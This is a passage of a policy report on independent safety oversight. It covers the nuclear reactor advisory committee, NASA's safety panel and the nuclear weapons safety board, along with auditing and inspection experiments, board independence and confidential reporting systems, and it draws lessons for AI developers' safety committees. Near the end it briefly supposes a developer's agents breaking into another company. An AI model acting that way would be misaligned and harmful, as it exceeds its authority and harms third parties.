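| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in statute since 1957 | Applications to build and run nuclear reactors | The nuclear regulator | The regulator and the public | Nothing, but the regulator can't keep its reports secret |
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, since 1967 | NASA's safety | NASA's Administrator | The Administrator and, since 2005, Congress | Nothing |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), since 1988 | Nuclear weapons plants and laboratories | The president, with the Senate's consent | The Energy Secretary, Congress and the public | Access to information, and a public answer to each formal recommendation |

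### The Fermi reactor letter

In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for permission to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces more fuel than it uses. The core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted the year before. The AEC was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and licensing it.

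The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was then a panel of experts that the AEC had set up for itself. In June 1956 it wrote to the commission that there wasn't yet enough information to be confident that the reactor could run safely at that site. The AEC didn't publish the letter, but one of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, told members of Congress about the committee's doubts. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked for a copy. The AEC offered him one on the condition that his committee keep it confidential, and he refused. In August the commission issued the construction permit, reasoning that the companies could settle the open questions before they applied to operate the reactor.

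Anderson's committee had an unusually strong right to information. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. Despite that right, Anderson hadn't obtained a letter he could discuss in public. But the committee also had exclusive control over every bill on nuclear power, so it could change the rules.

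In 1957 Congress made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a statutory body. The committee had to review every application for a power reactor or a large test reactor, and its report had to go into the public record unless it contained classified information. NRC's *ACRS 1957 Letter Reports* lists four letters on individual reactors from that November. In one of them, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), the committee told the AEC's chairman that it was reporting under the new law on a test reactor planned for a site three miles from Sandusky, Ohio.

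The AEC still chose the committee's members and could still license a reactor over their objections, but it could no longer hide that it had overruled them. Lawmakers, journalists and people living near a proposed reactor could all read the committee's letter, which gave the committee a broader reporting line than a confidential briefing to Congress would have. The AEC also had a harder time using the committee as cover, because outsiders could compare the committee's advice with the AEC's decision.

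Congress didn't stop the Fermi reactor. Trade unions challenged the permit, and the Supreme Court ruled for the AEC in 1961. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't quite prove the committee right, since its members objected in 1956 to missing evidence and the builders had ten years to supply more.

### NASA's panel before Columbia

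The panel that Congress created after the Apollo fire at first advised only NASA's Administrator, who appointed its members and could replace them.

Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the panel warned that the shuttles faced safety trouble unless NASA's budget rose. NASA then removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants, according to Dawn's *Dissenting aides were sacked by NASA*, which relays a *New York Times* report. Some of those removed said NASA was trying to suppress their criticism. NASA conceded it had forced them out, but said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger and more skilled people. Another member, the retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, was so upset that he resigned. The timing is consistent with the removed members' account but doesn't prove NASA's motive.

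In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. He feared that postponed upgrades would slowly use up its safety margins without anyone noticing when they were gone, though he didn't expect trouble on the next few flights.

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, after insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. The panel had publicly warned about money, ageing equipment and upgrades, so a larger budget might not have prevented this accident. But Congress, which sets NASA's budget, had received the warning nine months earlier from someone who knew the shuttle programme well.

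Congress and the official investigators then criticised the panel for its lack of influence, FlightGlobal reported. This was harsh, given that the panel was an advisory body and NASA could replace its members. Some members complained that NASA hadn't taken their worries about the shuttle seriously enough, according to *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003). For example, the panel wanted an escape system that would work throughout a shuttle flight, and its report used the words "no commitment". That March, Frederick Gregory, a senior NASA official, objected that this wording made it sound as though NASA had given up, NASA Watch records.

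All nine members of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and both its consultants resigned in September 2003. The panel's chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that this would give NASA and Congress the freedom to reshape it, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). Eight weeks later, NASA rebuilt the panel that reviews it, announcing nine new members and a new charter (NASA, 2003). Congress changed the reporting line in NASA's 2005 authorisation act, which required the panel to send its annual report to lawmakers as well as to the Administrator.

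### The panel and the return to the Moon

The panel now publicly reports on its meetings. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) describes its October 2026 meeting. NASA plans to land astronauts near the Moon's south pole in 2028 on the Artemis IV mission. Administrator Jared Isaacman wants them to land before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China lands its own astronauts.

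The panel had several objections:

- The landers are new designs that must refuel in space, and nobody has yet transferred the very cold propellants they use from one spacecraft to another in orbit.
- NASA requires only one landing test without a crew. The lander has to restart its engine on the surface, but it doesn't have to take off and return to lunar orbit.
- The south pole has steep slopes, low sunlight and extreme temperatures, and astronauts would have fewer ways to abandon the mission than the Apollo crews had.

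The panel planned to formally recommend that NASA re-examine the objectives of Artemis IV and possibly the design of the whole system. Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, can decline the recommendation. He had already changed the preceding mission, Artemis III, from a Moon landing to a rehearsal in Earth orbit, and the panel praised him for it. The praise doesn't prove that the panel caused the change, but Isaacman had given up one risky plan despite a tight political deadline.

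Because the panel speaks in public, outsiders can also correct it. Charlie Precourt, a member and former astronaut, said the panel had been told that fuelling a lander would take 22 launches. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is building one of the landers, replied on social media that the number was six to eight. If the panel was wrong, NASA and Congress could find out before relying on its figure. A confidential committee at an AI developer has no similar way to learn that managers gave it a wrong figure.

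### Recommendations on nuclear weapons sites

The Department of Energy (DOE) builds and maintains American nuclear warheads and sets the safety rules for the sites where it does so. For decades it had little outside oversight. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* reports that Congress created the board (DNFSB) in response to 1980s news reports of contaminated soil and water and violations of worker safety rules. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) describes the board's mission as giving independent advice to a Secretary of Energy who is both "operator and regulator" of these sites.

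The DNFSB should have five members, all experts in nuclear safety, with no more than three from the same political party. Its strongest tool is the formal recommendation. The Secretary doesn't have to follow one but must answer it publicly (Exchange Monitor, *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38*). Rejecting safety advice in public is embarrassing, and for many years no Secretary did it. AllGov's undated profile lists no formal rejections since the board's founding. DOE has since rejected at least one, a 2019 recommendation on protecting workers at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina from radioactive tritium in a serious accident.

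Even a perfect acceptance rate would have been misleading, because DOE can accept a recommendation and then take years to carry it out. In 2012 the board urged the Secretary to decontaminate a building at Savannah River, where a fire could have exposed more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times above the recommended annual limit. Six years later DOE still hadn't resolved the problem to the board's satisfaction, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018). Meta's Oversight Board has the same difficulty with recommendations that stay "in progress".

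### The 2018 order and Congress's answer

In May 2018 DOE issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to the contractors who run the weapons sites. Defense Daily's *Federal safety board details fears lost access nuclear weapons sites* reported that the board questioned DOE officials about the order at a hearing.

Congress sided with the board and rewrote the rules on access in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which became law in December 2019. The DNFSB (2026) sets out the current rules in an April 2026 letter to the Secretary. DOE must give "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary for its work. The Secretary may deny a person access only if that person lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the access for their duties. The board may also see drafts and internal deliberations, provided it doesn't publish them.

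This last rule separates the question of who may read a document from the question of who may publish it, which organisations often treat as one. DOE can't withhold a draft from the board on the grounds that its release would be harmful, since the board already has a legal duty to keep it confidential. Britain's oversight board for Huawei's telecoms equipment has had to deal with the same distinction.

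GAO later concluded that DOE was wrong to claim it could decide what the board should see. In 2021 Congress told DOE and the board to write down how they would work together, and they signed an agreement in February 2022, almost four years after the original order.

### One member out of five

The same 2020 law weakened the board in another way. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the law stopped members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms ended. This makes it harder for a president to keep a favoured member without a new Senate vote, but seats also empty sooner when nobody nominates a successor.

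The board needs three members for a quorum. The DNFSB's *Press Releases* list a loss of quorum in October 2023 and the arrival of a new member, Patricia Lee, in September 2024. Her arrival restored the quorum until the chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025 and left two members. One of them finished his term that October, leaving Lee as the only member, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The board therefore had a quorum for about five of the 33 months between October 2023 and July 2026.

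Presidents of both parties contributed to the board's vacancies. President Biden announced a nominee in May 2024 who never joined the board. The board last had all five members before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). The Senate shares responsibility because it has to confirm nominees.

After a year without a quorum, the board can't issue formal recommendations, The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025. It can still give advice, but the Secretary no longer has to respond publicly. The board's roughly 130 employees have kept working, and before he left, the acting chairman gave senior staff the authority to demand reports from DOE, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes staff still assessing the plutonium facility at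 Los Alamos that autumn.

### The refusals of 2026

Some DOE officials argued that they didn't have to answer certain requests while the board lacked a quorum. The board replied that DOE's duty to cooperate doesn't depend on how many members the board has.

On 10 March 2026 two senior DOE officials sent a memo to the managers of the department's sites. They correctly noted that the board only advises and has no authority over non-nuclear buildings or the safety of the weapons themselves. But they also told managers to withhold draft standards and internal deliberations from the board, and to refer any request they had doubts about to headquarters instead of answering it. The board objected that DOE had taken the same position on drafts in 2018 and that Congress had changed the law in response. It added that the memo left out a sentence of the law entitling the board to any information on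 weapons that it needs for its work.

The law requires the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to report to Congress every six months on any refusals to give it access. The board reported none in July 2025 (DNFSB, 2025). In January 2026 it reported no formal refusals but complained of delays (DNFSB, 2026). In July 2026 it listed eight explicit refusals and called its problems with access the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026).

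In one case, DOE had permanently exempted two projects from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. When the board asked for the technical reviews behind the exemptions, DOE refused, saying they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". In another case, the board's staff wanted to review the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, because a stray current could be very dangerous. DOE took part in two meetings, then suspended its help on 11 March, one day after the memo's date, while it considered whether the board had the authority to conduct the review. The board couldn't complete the review.

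The July report also exposed a gap in the law, which requires the board to list requests that the Secretary has formally denied but not those he leaves unanswered. The board therefore listed another 17 overdue items as "constructive denials", although events had since made two of them moot. It had given the Secretary until 30 May to confirm or reverse the earlier refusals, but he hadn't replied by 10 July.

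The report gave the dispute publicity it might not otherwise have had. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* (Neugeboren, 2026) was still covering the dispute in late November. That month, *Virtual Briefing* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, still described DOE as denying the board's requests and the White House as failing to nominate enough members. According to Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*, the House passed a defence bill in July that would authorise up to $45 million for the board, money that can keep the staff at work but doesn't fill the four empty seats.

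### What the line to Congress protected

Statutes protected these boards well against closure. The DNFSB has continued with a single member, and no Administrator or Energy Secretary could close a board without new legislation, whereas Google and DeepMind were able to close theirs themselves.

It protected the members much less. NASA removed most of a panel after an unwelcome warning. Two presidents left the DNFSB short of members without dismissing anybody, since an official who wants a weaker board can wait for members' terms to expire.

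Congress defended the boards' access to information and their right to publish, but it took about 19 months to overturn the substance of DOE's 2018 order. An AI developer could launch five models in that time at the pace of major releases that Gomez and colleagues cite. DOE returned to much the same position six years later, so someone must be willing to enforce a legal right to information each time it is challenged.

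It also mattered who received the report. In 1956 one committee controlled all nuclear legislation, and its chairman took the AEC's secrecy personally. Congress disbanded that committee in 1977. Blomberg's warning about the shuttle went to a subcommittee that had many other concerns and no single decision to make. A report to "Congress" may go to hundreds of people, none of whom is required to respond.

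The reporting line is useful despite the vacancies and refusals. Outsiders know the number of refusals at DOE, their dates and the reasons given only because the board had to tell Congress. No comparable list exists for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so nobody outside the company can tell whether managers have ever refused it anything.

Some of the weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. A law could let members serve until their successors arrive, and it could treat silence after 30 days as a refusal that must be reported to a named congressional committee. It could also divide the appointments, as California's rejected SB 1047 would have done. If the governor had left all five of his seats empty, the board would still have had four members chosen by legislative leaders, one short of a majority.

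## Experiments, statistics and surveys on independent review

An experiment that randomly assigns independent reviewers to some organisations can separate the effect of independence from everything else that was happening at the time, which case histories can't do. Too few companies have safety review boards to run such an experiment, so the nearest evidence concerns people who check factories, workplaces and company accounts, where thousands of cases are available.

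### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must send the state regulator a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure their air and water pollution. The court that created this system in 1996 let each plant choose and pay its own auditor, but added safeguards. For example, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports.

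Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

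The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. A lottery left about half the plants under the old rules and gave the rest four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
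3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules, which allowed a direct comparison. These are approximate shares across all pollutants:

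| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors put 73% of their readings for fine airborne particles just below the legal limit, but rechecks found only 19% in that range. Readings just below the limit made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

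The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but usually threatened closure or cut off the electricity when a reading was more than ten times the limit. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

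The experiment's main weakness is that the four changes were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much the independent payment achieved by itself. The changes probably reinforced one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still have invented the readings if nobody had checked them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus began at the same time at every plant under the new rules, so something else that changed at those plants that year could have contributed. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might have started colluding with the auditors.

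The results convinced Gujarat's regulator to approve random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and to introduce the reform in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research.

Under the White House commitment of September 2026, each AI developer is to hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules. The developers could instead pay into a common fund and let a public body assign auditors from an approved list. Assigning auditors would be harder than in Gujarat because few people are qualified to audit AI developers, and an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive.

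### Random safety inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the agency had not selected. It counts injuries from insurance claims instead of the employers' own logs, because inspectors often make employers keep better logs, and injuries then appear to rise. A new safety board could likewise increase the number of incidents an AI developer records.

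In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and that the decline in injuries lasted at least five years. The researchers found no harm to the businesses, but some estimates were imprecise. For example, the effect on sales could have been anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

The researchers didn't know which employers had been in the agency's lottery, so they chose a comparison group by matching industry, region and size. A Department of Labor review rated the study's evidence "moderate" because some unmeasured difference between the groups could have contributed to the result.

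A larger study of federal inspections randomly selected workplaces for inspection from a group of 13,251 especially hazardous ones. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, serious injuries fell by 3% at the selected workplaces over the year of the inspection and the next three years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the funder called the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong. Some selected workplaces were never inspected, and 24% of those not selected were inspected within three years, which made the effect of inspections harder to measure. In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction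 of 9%.

These studies compare inspection with no inspection, so they don't measure the effect of independence. All the inspectors worked for the government and could cite employers for violations. The results suggest that outside checks with legal force prevent some harm, though much less than the Gujarat figures on false reports might imply.

Johnson and colleagues also calculate that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would help most. A part-time safety committee can similarly choose between reviewing whatever managers put on its agenda and looking for the activities where its attention would prevent the most harm. At OpenAI in early 2026, those activities might have included unmonitored internal tests.

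### Who pays supply-chain auditors

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, blocked fire exits and similar violations. They sometimes miss a great deal. In 2012, weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them behind locked emergency exits.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries by one large auditing company. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when the team included somebody who had audited the factory before. Other features of the team mattered about as much. For example, teams with more training reported more violations,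 and mixed-gender teams reported 7% more than all-male teams.

The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories can't explain these results. But who paid was not decided at random, and nobody repeated the audits to check the true number of violations. A returning auditor might report fewer problems because the factory had fixed them, although the researchers allowed for the general decline in violations from one audit to the next. They also found that auditors were assigned mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that friendly auditors went to particular factories.

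An 8% difference is small compared with the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat, though the two figures measure different things. In Gujarat, the reform changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor earned, and the auditor's risk of getting caught. In the supply chains, the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, even when the factories paid. The studies suggest that changing the source of a reviewer's fee won't achieve much if nobody checks the reviewer's work.

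### Independent directors and audit committees

Far more data exist on company boards. An independent director has no job at the company and no other tie that might compromise their judgement. A board's audit committee oversees the company's accounts. Its task resembles a safety committee's because, in both cases, managers supply the information and want it to look good.

*Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (Klein, 2000) measures unusual accounting adjustments, which managers can use to make profits look better or worse than they were, at 687 large American companies. The adjustments were larger where independent directors lacked a majority on the audit committee. Once they had a majority, giving them the remaining seats made no measurable difference. The adjustments were also larger where the chief executive sat on the committee that set executives'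 pay, and smaller where a major outside shareholder sat on the audit committee. The published version (Klein, 2002) adds that the adjustments grew sharply when companies made their boards or audit committees less independent.

These patterns don't prove that independence caused better accounts, because a company with honest managers may be more willing to appoint outsiders. A change in the rules allows a better test. In December 1999, the main American stock exchanges began to require audit committees with at least three members, all of them independent. Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes ... Benefit Investors?*, followed 1,122 companies through the change. Shares in companies that had to change their committees didn't rise as the rule approached, which suggests that investors didn't expect it to help. Those companies' accounts didn't become more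 reliable afterwards either. About 2% of the companies, including Apple and Costco, used an exception to keep a member who wasn't independent, citing that person's experience and expertise.

Research on whole boards is no more encouraging. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) found that unprofitable American companies tended to add independent directors, but found no evidence that this helped. *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013) found that companies with more independent boards performed worse before 2002 and better afterwards. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a major law on company governance, that year after the energy company Enron, where eleven of the fourteen directors were independent, collapsed amid an accounting scandal.

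Most of this research measures benefits to shareholders, and a safety committee could reduce profits while doing its job well. The findings on company accounts are more relevant because they concern whether directors get accurate information from managers. They suggest that independence matters most when a committee has little of it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had no known managers among its members since Sam Altman left, and Anthropic's trustees can't hold a financial stake in the company. Both bodies may therefore benefit more from better information and staff than from stricter membership rules, which would also fit Adams and Ferreira's argument that managers tell independent boards less. But the data only record whether a director is independent, so they can't show how much an individual tie matters, such as a director's shares in one of OpenAI's suppliers.

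### Expert opinion

Surveys can show which arrangements specialists favour when nobody has measured the effects. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups a list of 50 proposed practices for developers of advanced AI. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with all 50, including a board risk committee and an internal audit team that reports to the directors. The most popular proposals, with 98% support, included pre-release risk assessments and outside audits of models.

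Such broad agreement makes the survey less useful for choosing between proposals. A respondent who wants both a board committee and internal auditors hasn't said which to pay for first, or whether the committee should be able to veto a launch. The researchers also chose whom to ask, and surveyed them before OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee. The survey is best read as a record of what specialists wanted before companies and governments acted. The EU's code of practice has since asked developers for oversight by an independent body and for internal or outside auditors, although nobody had tested either at an AI company.

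### From factories to frontier models

A standing safety board makes far fewer decisions than an auditor, which weakens the threat of a recheck. Suppose each case has a one in five chance of being rechecked. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so a dishonest team with a full schedule would have had a 0.8¹⁵ chance of escaping every recheck, or about 4%. A board that reviewed three major AI releases a year would have a 0.8³ chance, or 51%. Lowering that to 4% would require rechecking about two-thirds of its decisions.

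Rechecking also requires a right answer to compare against, which pollution readings and some AI safety tests have. Outsiders could rerun a random selection of a developer's tests without warning and publish how often the results differed. The UK's AI Security Institute did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, though only after OpenAI had released the model.

A board must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which nobody can measure as directly. Suppose a board puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% per release when the real figure is 5%. Over ten releases, or about three years at the pace Gomez and colleagues cite, there would still be a 60% chance of no catastrophe, compared with 90% if the board were right. A clean record therefore can't establish which figure is correct, so paying board members for accuracy, as Gujarat did with its auditors, wouldn't work for this part of their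 job.

The lesson about who chooses and pays the reviewer should carry over better, because it depends more on the reviewer's incentives than on the subject. A board member who wants to be reappointed has a reason to please whoever makes the appointment. The size of the effect could still be very different, because board members have public reputations to protect and may care more about preventing a catastrophe than an auditor in Gujarat cared about pollution from a textile plant.

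### Agreement and conflict with the case histories

The Gujarat results and the nuclear cases both show the need to check information at its source. Auditors in Gujarat wrote reports that satisfied a regulator who rarely verified them, and at Davis-Besse several reviewers relied on the plant's assurance that its reactor lid was clean. INPO learned how bad conditions were at Peach Bottom by reading the original interviews. In both Gujarat and Pennsylvania, evidence also had more effect when somebody could impose a serious penalty. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because they risked closure, and Philadelphia Electric replaced its leaders after the NRC had shut its reactors.

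The evidence conflicts on whether reviewers can be independent of a company that pays them. DeepMind chose, paid and eventually closed its panel of health reviewers, yet the panel published criticisms and got the company to fix security weaknesses. Gujarat's auditors were also paid by the plants they audited, and they routinely lied. The DeepMind reviewers' freedom to publish may explain some of the difference, since anyone could read and challenge their reports. They also had much less reason to please the company than an auditor who depended on the next contract, because they were unpaid at first and had other careers.

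The results on returning auditors also seem to clash with the experience of INPO and BP, where reviewers gained influence by coming back, but both can be true. A familiar auditor may notice or report slightly less, but somebody has to return to check whether a company has kept its promises. A board can get most of the benefits of both continuity and fresh reviewers if it stays in place and keeps its records but regularly changes the specialists who examine the models.

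Applying the inspection studies to rare disasters requires more caution, because they measured injuries common enough to count at a few hundred or a few thousand workplaces. BP's injury rates were falling before the Texas City explosion, and an inspection programme could likewise cut everyday accidents by 9% without changing the risk of a disaster.

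## How other fields protect confidential safety findings

A safety review board often needs to read material it can't publish, such as trade secrets, unfinished results or details that would help an attacker. Clinical trials, nuclear power, aviation, hospitals and telecoms all have arrangements that let people other than the managers in charge examine such material. These arrangements differ mainly in who receives a summary and how much the public eventually learns.

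### Clinical trials

A large drug trial can last for years, and early results may suggest that the drug works or does harm. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, shouldn't see these results because it might change the trial to suit them. Doctors might stop enrolling patients if they heard that one treatment was ahead. Early results are also unreliable. If a drug has no effect and researchers check for one five times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, they have about a 14% chance of finding a false effect.

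Somebody still has to protect the patients. A data monitoring committee, made up of doctors, statisticians and other experts, therefore reviews the results while the trial is running:

1. A statistician who isn't running the trial prepares the data for each meeting.
2. In an open session, the committee discusses matters such as enrolment and missing data with the sponsor and the trial's leaders.
3. In a closed session, only the committee and the statistician see how patients on each treatment are doing.
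4. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, normally without revealing the results behind its advice.
5. The sponsor decides what to do.

US rules require a data monitoring committee only for research on emergency treatments for patients who can't give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Other sponsors may choose to appoint one. Draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would keep the steering committee that manages a trial out of the monitoring committee's closed sessions too, Clinical Leader (2024) reported. The FDA also wants monitoring committees to see data on whether a drug works as well as on its side effects, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*. A side effect that would be unacceptable in an ineffective drug may be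 worth risking in one that saves lives.

Two trials of HA-1A, an antibody for sepsis, illustrate a breach of these rules and their purpose. In the first, around 1990, the sponsor's vice president for research and development attended a closed session and saw interim results based on two-thirds of the data. The company later changed its analysis plan, and regulators couldn't rule out that it had chosen the new plan to suit the results. The FDA declined to approve the drug and asked for a second trial. The sponsor stopped that trial in January 1993, after an interim analysis raised concern about deaths among patients without the type of infection the drug targeted. Of these patients, 41% of those given the drug had died in the final figures, compared with 37% of those on a placebo. The difference could have been chance, but the drug hadn't helped the patients with the targeted infection either.

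A recommendation to continue reveals only that the committee has seen no reason to stop. Sponsors sometimes need to know more, for instance to plan another trial. At a public meeting, the FDA (2001) advised them to ask for as little as possible. A sponsor might need to know only whether the trial's chance of success is above 60%, and the committee can answer that without handing over any data. A board at an AI developer could likewise confirm that a model had stayed below a danger threshold without publishing the test.

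A clinical trial's sponsor usually chooses and pays the committee that monitors safety, and can reject its advice. The findings are confidential at first, but if the sponsor publishes the trial or submits it for approval, other experts can examine the results and ask why the trial continued.

### Nuclear power

Besides its confidential plant evaluations, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) runs a network that collects accounts of equipment failures and other incidents. Its analysts ask plant workers for candid comments, and INPO sends the resulting reports to its members and some other companies. It has also shared them with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since 1982, as the D.C. Circuit (1991) noted in an early ruling on whether the public could see them. The NRC cannot release the reports without INPO's consent.

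In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, asked the NRC for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act gives the public access to government records but exempts confidential commercial information. Courts treated information as confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would seriously harm the provider's competitive position.

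The NRC conceded that it could order the plants to hand over the reports, so it wouldn't have lost access to them. The argument was about the reports' quality, because workers might say less if they expected the public to read their comments. In 1991 three judges asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on this point. The full court then set their ruling aside and reheard the case, leaving the request unanswered.

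The D.C. Circuit settled the dispute in INPO's favour, by seven votes to four, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). It held that commercial information a company volunteers to the government is confidential if the company wouldn't normally publish it. The majority considered it "a matter of common sense" that breaking a promise of secrecy would discourage cooperation. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected that companies could now make information confidential by withholding it for long enough. She also thought the reports would have helped the public judge how well the NRC was doing its job.

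The campaigners also worried that a regulator could agree to keep a danger from the public in exchange for learning about it. They alleged that the NRC had planned to require much more reporting until INPO offered a voluntary system instead. The majority replied that the Act doesn't require agencies to use their powers in whatever way would release the most information.

In a 2019 case about grocery sales, the Supreme Court dropped the requirement to show serious competitive harm, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now qualifies as confidential at least when its owner actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would have required some genuine harm to the owner's business, beyond embarrassment. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the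 Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the ruling could make some companies more willing to share information. The ruling would probably cover many safety findings that an AI developer gave a federal agency under a promise of privacy.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

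The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, gives pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics a way to pass on such warnings. NASA runs it for the FAA, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It works in four steps:

1. Somebody who has made or seen a mistake sends NASA a report, with their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the sender with questions.
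3. They return the strip and remove details that could identify the people involved.
4. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and adds many of the anonymous reports to a public database.

FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes that nobody else has noticed.

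Airlines pool flight-recorder data and staff reports in an FAA programme run by the nonprofit MITRE. An airline can compare itself with the industry but can't look up a competitor's record. An FAA rule also lets the agency withhold safety information from the public if companies submitted it voluntarily.

Anonymity of this kind depends on having many contributors. A report about an airliner that descended too early could come from any of thousands of crews. But if one of half a dozen frontier developers reported that its agents had broken into another company, journalists might identify the developer within a day.

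### Hospitals

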